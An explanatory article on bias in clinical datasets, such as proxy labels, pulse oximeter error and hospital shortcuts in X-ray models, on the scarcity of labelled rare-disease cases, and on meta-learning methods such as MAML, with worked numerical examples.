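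The 5% limit is on the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, but a clinician would care more about the share of real emergencies that go unheard, and the two can differ. In a separate analysis of all the VTaC alarms, run fifteen times on different divisions of the data, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms under the 5% limit. When Syed and Yasaei relaxed the limit to 10%, it silenced 690, or 16%. They also tried a stricter limit of 2%, but the test almost never found a setting that passed, mostly because there were too few labelled alarms to prove that any setting was that safe.

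In 304 of the 5,037 recordings, there was no usable pulse or blood pressure signal to check the ECG against. Part of the system learned to score how reliable each recording was, and the score changed when the signals were degraded. Surprisingly, letting the system silence an alarm only when that score was high did not improve its results on either clean or damaged recordings.

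## How does bias get into clinical datasets?

Bias is error that pushes results in the same direction each time, for all patients or for one group. A loose electrode, by contrast, can make a heart rate look too fast or too slow, and such errors tend to cancel out over many patients. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove bias.

Suppose a blood pressure cuff gives readings that scatter around the truth by about 10 points (s) and also reads 5 points too low on average (b). The expected squared error of an average over n patients is

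b² + s²/n

With four patients, the noise and bias terms are each 25. With 400 patients, the noise term falls to 0.25 but the bias term is still 25, so the average is very precise and about 5 points too low. In a study of a dozen patients, noise may hide a bias of this size. Using thousands of other patients' records, as pretraining and meta-learning do, reduces the noise but may leave the bias unchanged.

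### Who ends up in the data

A hospital's records cover only the people who reached it. MIMIC, a public collection of intensive care records that Che and colleagues used to test GRU-D, comes from a single hospital in Boston, so it reflects who lives nearby and whom that hospital's doctors send to intensive care.

Hospital admission can also create patterns that do not exist in the wider population. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, one in ten has diabetes, one in ten has gallstones, and neither condition affects the other. Each condition independently gives a person a 40% chance of a hospital stay, and 2% of people with neither are admitted for some other reason. The hospital then admits 64 people with both conditions, 360 with only diabetes, 360 with only gallstones and 162 with neither. Gallstones affect 15% of its patients with diabetes and 69% of those without. A model trained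 on these records would associate diabetes with a lower risk of gallstones, although the two are unrelated in the town.

Datasets built from volunteers can also be biased, because volunteers differ from the general population. UK Biobank, a health database used in more than 3,200 published papers, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, found that 8.3% of those invited from the least deprived areas joined, compared with 3.1% from the most deprived. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among participants was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. A model trained on these volunteers might rank people correctly by risk but still predict risks that are far too low for the general public.

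Researchers disagree about how much unrepresentative participants matter in studies that link risk factors to disease. Fry and colleagues argued that such links may still hold widely. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) tested a related claim using facts recorded in both UK Biobank and the 2011 census, such as age, employment and self-reported health. They compared 21 associations between pairs of these facts, and all were biased among the volunteers. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank, they were about half a point less likely, with a tiny margin of error because there were 491,268 participants.

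The links between lifestyle and death were less affected, and most changed little when van Alten and colleagues corrected for volunteering, which supports Fry's side. Physical activity was an exception. Before the correction, people who did none died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week, and after it, at 2.03 times the rate.

### When cost stands in for illness

Some datasets include the right people but train the model to predict the wrong quantity. This can happen with a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest. The best-known example in medicine is using the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it.

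Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which chronically ill patients get extra nursing and more appointments. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues published a study of one such algorithm in *Science*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the algorithm's designers used patients' spending to measure medical need. This was convenient because many datasets contain costs, and the figures need little cleaning.

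Obermeyer's team compared the program's risk scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The NIHCM foundation's summary, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, reports that at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure. The researchers then simulated an even-handed threshold by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 18% to 47%.

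The program could have predicted cost perfectly and still produced this gap. Black patients had lower bills than equally ill White patients, partly because poorer patients use medical services less and have more trouble getting to them. White patients outnumbered Black patients by seven to one in the data, but adding more Black patients would not have solved the problem, because their bills would also have been low for how ill they were.

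The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the gap may be a different size elsewhere. The gap in the study may also be larger than 4.8 against 3.8, because only diagnosed chronic illnesses are counted and patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

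A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much light the finger absorbs. Melanin also absorbs light, so the reading can depend on skin colour.

Researchers measured the effect in patients at the University of Michigan Hospital from January through July 2020. They paired oximeter readings with far more accurate readings from arterial blood, taken within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was dangerously low, below 88%, in 11.7% of the 749 pairs from Black patients and 3.6% of the 2,778 from white patients. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed the figures. In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0% and 6.2%.

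These figures come only from patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial sample, so they probably overstate how often the problem occurs on a whole ward. The researchers also compared patients by race without measuring skin colour. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* nonetheless found the same pattern in a quite different group, general-ward patients at American veterans' hospitals. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that people with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse, but that the evidence was too thin for firm conclusions about differences in harm between racial groups.

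In a training set, a reading of 94% looks the same whoever it came from. A model could partly correct for this if it also learned from arterial results. If researchers use the oximeter to define the label, for example by counting any reading under 90% as low oxygen, patients whose low oxygen the device missed are labelled healthy in both the training and the test data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates pulse oximeters, published draft testing advice in January 2025. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test each new device on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone. The advice is not binding, and earlier advice had a limited effect. The agency recommended testing on a range of skin tones in 2013, yet Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the clearance summaries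 published since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

The draft has made slow progress. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction." A final version is now among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Better oximeters would improve future records, but researchers will be training models on readings from the old ones for years.

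### Disease that nobody recorded

Faulty measurement can also make a disease look absent or milder than it is. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night, and doctors grade severity by the number of these events per hour. Under a common rule, an event counts only if the oximeter shows blood oxygen falling by at least four percentage points.

*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a test of this rule in two large American studies that had also recorded airflow. The share of breathing disturbances that met the oxygen rule was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored events by the heart's response instead, they found no comparable difference. This suggests that the gap comes from the oxygen scoring, although it does not rule out a real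 difference in how far oxygen falls.

A gap of this size can change a diagnosis. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have 28 disturbances an hour. If 60% of the white patient's disturbances pass the oxygen rule, the score is about 17, which is moderate apnoea on the usual scale. If the Black patient's share is a fifth lower, at 48%, the score is about 13, which is mild. A patient with fewer disturbances could fall below the threshold for diagnosis and be recorded in a dataset as not having the disease.

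A disease often goes unrecorded because nobody looked for it. If two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 cases, but doctors have diagnosed 80 in the first group and 50 in the second, a model trained on the diagnoses will learn that the second group has a lower risk. Its predictions will look well calibrated in both groups if researchers test them against the same kind of diagnoses. Models can also learn to recognise people who see doctors often. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

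Medical rules can also cause under-diagnosis. Laboratories used to interpret breathing tests with different expected values for different races, so the same weak result could count as abnormal in a white patient and normal in a Black patient. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race should no longer be used to interpret the tests. A dataset that spans the change may give two patients with identical lungs different labels because they were tested in different years.

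### The hospital in the X-ray

Bias can also come from combining sources that are each reasonable on their own. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

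A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored much lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. The combined score was higher because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH, so the network could often rank a pneumonia image above one without pneumonia by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

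A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could identify it from most regions of an image alone.

To show that the networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed by design only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%.

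| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana it always did worse than the network trained on balanced data, although the scores there are imprecise because only 39 images showed pneumonia. Part of the original difference in prevalence came from labelling. At Mount Sinai, the software that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

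Data from a single hospital can still be biased. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart in every test image. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the scanner difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

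Research on new or rare diseases is especially exposed to bias because the cases often come from one place and the healthy comparison group from another. All the patients from one hospital then have the disease and all those from the other don't, a more extreme imbalance than any in the table. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams published highly accurate X-ray models for the disease. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that such models did well on images from the sources they had trained on and poorly on images from others. They attribute this to features such as the type of X-ray machine and the patient's position in it.

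### Patients who did well because of treatment

Medical care changes the outcomes that models learn to predict. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with pneumonia, and 100 of them also have a serious lung disease. Without intensive care, 20% of those 100 would die, compared with 10% of the others. The doctors know this and send all 100 to intensive care, where 8% die. In the records, people with the lung disease now have a lower death rate than everyone else, and a model will learn to associate the disease with a lower risk of death.

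The 8% figure correctly forecasts what will happen under the hospital's current practice, but using it to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous, because doctors would send the sickest group home. To estimate the risk without treatment, researchers need to know who was treated and have data on comparable patients who were not. If doctors treat everyone with a condition, more records from the same hospital won't provide that comparison.

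Signs of treatment in an image can also reveal the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air trapped around it, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and then miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Testing at other hospitals might not expose this fault, because doctors there use chest tubes too.

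### What the corrections need

Reweighting, the standard correction for selection bias, gives more weight to people from under-represented groups. Each participant gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone like them would take part. By Fry's figures, a UK Biobank participant from the most deprived areas would count as about 32 people, and one from the least deprived areas as about 12.

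Van Alten and colleagues estimated these probabilities from census data on age, sex, education, housing and other characteristics. Their weights removed 87% of the bias on average in one set of associations, but the weights were built from the same characteristics that appeared in those associations. When the researchers left those characteristics out of the weights, the figure fell to about 69%. Weighting also reduces statistical power, because a few heavily weighted people dominate the results. The weighted database had the power of a representative sample 32% of its size. A study of 30 cases that lost as much would be left with the equivalent of about ten.

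Weighting requires outside data on the whole population, and it assumes that participants resemble non-participants with the same characteristics. It cannot represent people who never appear in the data. Van Alten and colleagues tested associations, so their results do not show whether a prediction model trained with such weights would work better in a clinic.

A wrong label should be replaced with a better one. When Obermeyer's team had the model predict the number of chronic illnesses as well as cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. This shows that the label caused most of the gap, but the large improvement is less surprising than it sounds because chronic illness was both the new target and the measure of the gap. The 2026 sleep study offers a more independent check. Among Black people in both groups of participants, severity scored by heart rate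 was associated with later heart disease or death, while severity scored by oxygen was not significantly associated with these outcomes. The researchers argue for a measurement that is accurate for everyone rather than separate diagnostic thresholds for each race.

To counter site shortcuts, researchers can give each hospital the same prevalence in the training data, as in the first row of Zech's table. This closed the gap with Indiana, though the AUROC of 0.739 was modest. The method requires cases from every hospital, and researchers may have to discard many images to equalise prevalence.

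Auditing compares a model's errors across groups of patients and can reveal problems that an overall score hides. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* says that the field has no agreed numerical method for routine audits. An audit also needs a benchmark that does not share the bias. Checking the care-management program against patients' actual costs might have found nothing wrong, and Obermeyer's team found the gap only because they also had clinical records. Rare conditions add another difficulty because there are few cases to test on. If a test set contains three cases from a minority group and the model finds two of them, its true detection rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

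## Why are there so few labelled cases of rare conditions?

Labelled cases of rare conditions are scarce in large part because few people have them. For most rare diseases, a large hospital has fewer than three patients in all, so a test set with three cases is not necessarily a sign of poor planning. Late diagnosis, missing codes and the difficulty of labelling and sharing records make the scarcity worse.

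### How rare is rare?

The official definitions of rare conditions come from laws that encourage companies to develop "orphan" medicines, which treat diseases with too few patients to repay the cost. The European Union's regulation, on its law portal EUR-Lex, covers serious conditions affecting "not more than five in 10 thousand persons", or 1 in 2,000. A new regulation that will take over these rules enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that the draft kept the 1 in 2,000 threshold.

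American law defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, according to the FDA. That number equalled 86 per 100,000 people when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983. With about 340 million Americans today, it now equals 59 per 100,000, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

*The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference list of rare diseases maintained by Orphanet, a network coordinated from Paris. In July 2025 the list held 6,527 diseases, which together affect an estimated 329 to 624 million people. The FDA puts the number of rare diseases at more than 10,000. Lucano and colleagues attribute such totals to merged databases that count subtypes, or different genetic causes of one disease, as separate diseases. Orphanet's own list would reach 9,784 if it counted its subtypes and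 broader groups.

The number of patients is less certain. The European Medicines Agency, in *Orphan designation*, puts it at 36 million in the EU, about 8% of the population. That is the top of an older estimate of 6–8%, which Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, traced to American publications that gave no supporting analysis. They added up the recorded prevalence of 3,585 diseases and arrived at 3.5–5.9% of people, or 263 to 446 million worldwide. Their total is cautious because it omits rare cancers, rare infections and the third of the remaining diseases that had no usable figure.

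For machine learning, how patients are spread across diseases matters more than how many there are in total. About 84% of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed affect fewer than one person in a million, while the 149 most common account for roughly 80% of patients. For 2,496 diseases, the only evidence was reports of individual patients, 85,680 in all worldwide, or about 34 per disease on average. A method that learns from five cases could therefore be useful for thousands of diseases but apply to only a small minority of people with a rare disease.

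### What one hospital can expect

Suppose a hospital group has records of 500,000 patients who are a cross-section of the population.

| Prevalence | Expected cases among 500,000 patients | People needed for 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 250 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 250 million |

These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the bottom of the table. A group with five expected cases has about a 12% chance of having two or fewer. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of having no cases is 61%.

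A specialist centre may treat dozens of patients with a disease that a general hospital never sees. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026), a review of diagnostic AI for children with rare diseases, notes that datasets tend to come from such centres. These centres provide more cases, but their patients may be the most severe or puzzling ones rather than a cross-section of people with the disease.

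Most diagnoses in hospital data are rare. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging data gaps of rare conditions in ICU*, grouped patients by main diagnosis and called a group rare if it included fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the patients in the dataset. By that rule, 383 of 587 diagnosis groups (65%) were rare in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care records, and 192 of 303 (63%) were rare in eICU, which covers more than 200 hospitals. A rare group had fewer than about 23 patients in MIMIC-III and about 70 in eICU.

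Many of these groups are not rare diseases in the legal sense. Fungal infections, one of the groups in MIMIC-III, are common in the population but seldom the main reason for a stay in intensive care. The rare groups also account for fewer patients than their number suggests. Even if each of the 383 had 23 patients, they would cover only 19% of the people in MIMIC-III.

There can be even fewer labelled cases than diagnosed patients, because the label is often an outcome rather than the disease. If 20 patients share a diagnosis and four of them die within 90 days, a model that predicts death within 90 days has four positive cases to learn from.

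### Patients without a diagnosis

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,507 people in Europe who had a confirmed rare disease or were close relatives of someone who did. The average time from first symptom to diagnosis was 4.7 years. The median was about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited five years or more. On average, patients saw a doctor within about five months, and the other 4.3 years passed after that. Nearly three-quarters had received at least one wrong diagnosis or had doctors dismiss their symptoms.

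Smaller studies report broadly similar delays. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* cites an average of 4.8 years among 324 patients in Galicia, Spain. In a Romanian survey, *Diagnostic pathways and unmet healthcare needs in rare diseases*, nearly half were diagnosed within six months of first seeing a doctor, and about a third waited a year or more. Faye and colleagues recruited largely through patient organisations and social media and left out anyone still waiting for a diagnosis, so their average is a rough guide.

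The mean delay to diagnosis is more useful than the median for counting cases. Suppose people develop a disease at a steady rate and live with it for 20 years. If diagnosis takes 4.7 years on average, then at any moment about a quarter of them (4.7 ÷ 20) have symptoms but no diagnosis. They would be labelled in training data as not having the disease. Of the 250 cases expected at a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, about 190 would be labelled correctly. Setting a fifth of those aside for testing would leave about 150 for training. The same losses would reduce five cases to three.

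Lucano and colleagues cite an estimate from expert centres that up to half of people with a rare disease remain undiagnosed after a full investigation.

Diagnosed patients can also be hard to find. Only 415 of Orphanet's 6,527 diseases, or 6.4%, correspond exactly to a code in ICD-10, the most widely used system of diagnosis codes. For most of the others, the closest code covers a broader group of diseases, so a search of billing records returns a mixture. SNOMED CT, a more detailed clinical vocabulary, has an exact match for 95% of the diseases, but that helps only in hospitals that use it.

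### The cost of a label and the limits on sharing

If codes cannot identify the cases, somebody has to read the files. At ten minutes a file, a specialist reading records at random would need about 330 hours to find one case of a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people, and nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten working years, if it affects 1 in 100,000. Researchers therefore read only the files that a code, keyword or model has flagged, as Hersh and colleagues did in their search for porphyria. This is far quicker, but it mostly finds patients who resemble the known ones.

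Few people are qualified to read and label these cases. NORD, an American patient organisation, lists more than 10,000 rare diseases but has full expert-written reports on only 1,320, according to *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*. Many diagnoses also depend on a genetic or biochemical test that the patient may not have had.

Hospitals could get more cases by combining their files, but privacy is a greater obstacle for rare diseases than for common ones. In a region of two million people, a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 has about 20 patients. Dividing them by sex and eight age bands gives 16 groups, averaging little more than one person each. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis, sex and approximate age could probably pick out the record, even with the name removed. Removing the age and region too would protect the patient but take away information that a model needs.

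### Why five cases may not resemble the sixth

Patients with the same rare diagnosis can differ greatly. More than two-thirds of Orphanet's diseases belong to more than one medical field, such as neurology and ophthalmology, because they affect several parts of the body. In children, the signs can also change with age. Zhu and colleagues add that patients are scattered across hospitals that test and treat them differently.

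Imagine a disease that takes one of four forms. It affects mainly the kidneys in 40% of patients, the lungs in 30%, the skin in 20% and the nerves in 10%. With five cases, there is a 59% chance that none has the nerve form (0.9⁵) and a 33% chance that none has the skin form (0.8⁵). Adding up the four possibilities, the probability that the sixth patient has a form absent from the first five is

0.4 × 0.6⁵ + 0.3 × 0.7⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.21

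About one new patient in five would have a form of the disease that was missing from the model's training data. With 50 cases, this would fall to about 0.05%.

### Why ordinary training fails

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how much each input counts. For example, a score with two weights could be a × first measurement + b × second measurement. If the model learns from one patient, whose measurements are both 1 and whose score should be 1, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. If the next patient's measurements are 1 and 0, the score is a, which could be any number.

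The problem is worse for larger models. A linear model with 99 variables and a constant has 100 weights, and it can separate almost any 100 patients perfectly, even if their labels are shuffled at random. A small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, has 41,984 weights if it reads 99 variables and keeps a running summary of 64 numbers. Large networks often work well even with more weights than examples. But when so many solutions fit the data, the details of the training method largely determine which one the computer picks, and five patients provide little evidence of whether it is a good one.

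If the rare cases are mixed with many healthy patients, a model can also do well by predicting "no" for everyone. When 1 in 2,000 people has the condition, that prediction is right for 99.95% of people. Training usually minimises log loss, a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer. For 500,000 patients, a model that gives each one a 50% risk has a total penalty of about 346,600. Giving everyone a risk of 0.05% reduces the total to about 2,150, a cut of more than 99%, without using any information about individual patients.

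Once a model has learned that a condition is rare, telling patients apart can reduce only the error that remains, and the model gets few chances to learn how. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of patients. With 256 patients in a batch and a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, 88% of batches contain no case.

Researchers can count each case many times so that the model doesn't ignore these cases. This inflates the predicted risks, which then need correcting. It also adds no information, since counting five cases 100,000 times each still provides data from only five patients.

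In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, networks trained on few patients made worse predictions. They trained three standard networks only on people with rare conditions and tested them on some of the rarest groups. The networks predicted death within 90 days of leaving hospital with AUROCs of 0.43, 0.49 and 0.61, around chance. When trained on patients with all conditions, the same networks scored between 0.75 and 0.79. The test groups were tiny, so the scores are rough, but the gap is large.

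Adding patients with other conditions did not always help. When predicting the remaining length of stay in eICU, the networks stayed near chance with or without them, possibly because discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as on illness. For deaths in intensive care, also in eICU, pooling conditions raised the AUROC from about 0.5 to between 0.73 and 0.77. These results are more mixed than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that pooling makes predictions worse in data from many hospitals.

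### Registries and federated learning

A registry records the same facts about patients with one disease, or a group of related diseases, from many hospitals. It can combine one or two cases per hospital into hundreds, and specialists can confirm the diagnoses as patients join. Shared disease codes make cases easier to combine, and the EU's standard set of fields for rare-disease registries includes Orphanet's codes.

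A registry that contains only people with a disease can help to predict who will get worse, but a diagnostic model also needs people without the disease, especially those with similar symptoms. If their data come from another source, the model may learn a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks did. A registry also leaves out everyone whose disease is undiagnosed.

Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which improves it on its own patients and returns only the new weights. In the standard method, the server averages them in proportion to the number of patients:

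w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) ÷ n

Here hospital k has n_k of the n patients, and w_k are its weights. The server sends out the average and the next round begins. If every hospital takes one step per round, using all its patients, the result is the same as training on the combined data. Hospitals usually take many steps to reduce communication, and then their models drift apart, particularly if their patients or labelling rules differ.

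If a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people, a hospital group with 500,000 patients could expect five cases, and twenty such groups could expect 100. With federated learning, each group would still have to find and label its own cases, and averaging the groups' models would not correct the errors of a group that used the wrong codes. Zhu and colleagues also object that federated learning, like other methods for dealing with scarce data, often overlooks differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

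The privacy protection is weakest for the rarest diseases. Researchers have shown that the weights hospitals return can reveal information about the training data, and if a hospital has only one patient with the disease, everything its update adds about the disease comes from that person. Hospitals can add random noise to their updates, but noise large enough to mask one patient's contribution is large relative to the combined contribution of five patients, though negligible relative to that of a thousand.

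Neither approach can increase the number of people who have a disease. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 450 patients in the EU, and most rare diseases are rarer than that. Once a model has learned from every patient with a disease, it can learn more only from people who have other diseases.

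## How does meta-learning learn a new task from a few examples?

Meta-learning prepares a model for a rare disease by first training it on other diseases that have plenty of labelled cases. Researchers repeatedly give the model only a handful of these cases and adjust it until it learns well from so few. Then they give it the few cases they have of the rare disease.

### An episode, step by step

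Suppose a hospital group has 200 diseases with at least 30 confirmed cases each, and wants a model that can learn to recognise another disease from five cases. Researchers set aside 40 of the 200 diseases for testing and train on the other 160. Training consists of thousands of short rounds, or episodes, and each one goes like this:

1. Pick one of the 160 diseases at random, say gout.
2. Draw five patients with gout and five without. These ten are the support set. Then draw 15 other patients with gout and 15 others without, who form the query set.
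3. Adapt the model to gout using only the support set.
4. Use the adapted model to predict who in the query set has gout, and compare the predictions with the labels.
5. Change the model's shared settings, such as the weights it had before step 3, in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

The next episode starts from the new shared settings and uses another disease, perhaps sarcoidosis. Unlike ordinary training, which improves a model's fit to the patients it learns from, episodes improve its predictions for patients it has not seen, after it has learned from ten others.

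After training, the researchers repeat steps 1 to 4 on the 40 held-out diseases. They skip step 5, so the query set only measures how well the model does. In clinical use, the query set is the next patients who come to the clinic. If a disease has only five known cases and all five go into the support set, none are left for testing, so the evidence that the model works has to come from the 40 held-out diseases.

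Episodes can make a dataset look larger than it is. Thirty patients with gout can form 142,506 different groups of five, but every group comes from the same 30 people.

Pachetti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed 80 few-shot studies of medical images and put the usual limit for "few-shot" at fewer than ten support examples per class. Researchers describe the size of a task in ways (the number of classes) and shots (the number of support examples per class). Telling gout from not-gout with five patients of each kind is a 2-way 5-shot task. The main methods differ in how they carry out step 3.

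### MAML learns where to start

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting weights that need only a small adjustment to give a good model for any of the diseases.

The adjustment is ordinary gradient descent. The loss, L, is the penalty for wrong predictions, and its gradient, ∇L, is the slope of the loss for each weight. Moving each weight a little way down its slope reduces the loss. If θ stands for the starting weights and α for the step size, adapting to one disease means

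θ' = θ − α∇L_support(θ)

The adapted weights θ' then make predictions for the query set. The outer update moves the starting weights so as to reduce the loss on those predictions:

θ ← θ − β∇L_query(θ')

Here β is another step size, and the gradient measures how the query loss changes when the starting weights θ change. Each outer update usually sums the query losses of several diseases.

A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates this. Suppose disease A has the loss ½(θ − 0)², which is lowest at θ = 0, and disease B has the loss ½·3(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4 and rises three times as steeply. For simplicity, assume the support and query patients give the same curve, and let α be 0.3.

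Joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses and ignores adaptation, settles at θ = 3. This is nearer to B's minimum than to A's because B's loss curve is steeper. One step of adaptation from there moves the weight to 2.1 for A and 3.9 for B, leaving a summed loss of about 2.22, nearly all of it from A.

MAML minimises the loss that remains after the step, which gives a starting weight of about θ = 0.23. This is close to A's best weight because the model learns A more slowly: one step covers only 30% of the distance to A's best weight, but 90% of the distance to B's. After one step, the summed loss is about 0.23, roughly a tenth of what it is with joint training.

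A disease whose loss curve has steepness ρ has weight ρ in determining the joint start and weight ρ(1 − αρ)² in determining the MAML start. For A and B, the joint weights are 1 and 3, and the MAML weights are 0.49 and 0.03.

However, MAML predicts poorly before adaptation. The summed loss is 21.3 at its starting point, against 6 at the joint start, so a MAML model that gets no labelled cases of the new disease may do worse than an ordinary one. MAML's advantage also depends on taking few steps, because ten steps from the joint start would bring the summed loss below 0.01. But with only five real patients, ten steps could fit the model to those five people but not to other patients.

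### How much the better start is worth

*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) shows when MAML finds a much better starting point than joint training does. In the paper's two-task example, if both tasks are equally fast to learn, the two methods choose the same starting point and MAML gains nothing. MAML gains a lot only when some tasks are slower to learn than others, and the slow tasks have solutions close to each other and far from those of the fast tasks. If the slow tasks' solutions are scattered, no single starting point is close to all of them.

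For linear models, they estimate that the error left by joint training is larger than the error left by MAML by a factor of about

1 + R²/r_H

where R is the distance between the centre of the slow tasks' solutions and the centre of the quick tasks' solutions, and r_H is the variance among the slow ones. If R² is twice r_H, joint training leaves about three times as much error. The formula assumes many more support examples than weights, which is the opposite of the situation with a rare disease, so it is a guide to which tasks suit MAML rather than a forecast of the gain.

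Their experiments with one example per class support the same conclusion. They used handwritten characters and made some tasks difficult by taking all five characters from one alphabet. MAML got 95.4% of the difficult test characters right when the difficult training tasks came from a single alphabet and the difficult test tasks from another. It got 81.2% right when the difficult tasks came from five alphabets in training and five others in testing. Joint training stayed between 45% and 49%.

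Difficult tasks also have to appear often enough in training. In an experiment with photographs, MAML's accuracy on difficult new tasks, where chance was 5%, fell from 21.7% to 11.8% when Collins and colleagues cut the share of difficult tasks in training from 99% to 1%. A hospital that trains a model on the diseases with the most cases may therefore be training it mainly on easy tasks.

Finn and colleagues illustrated MAML with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and position, and a small network had to reproduce the whole wave from as few as five points. A network trained on all the waves together failed because different waves have opposite values at the same place, and it had learned something close to their average. The MAML network recovered the wave's shape, even when all its points were in one half of the range.

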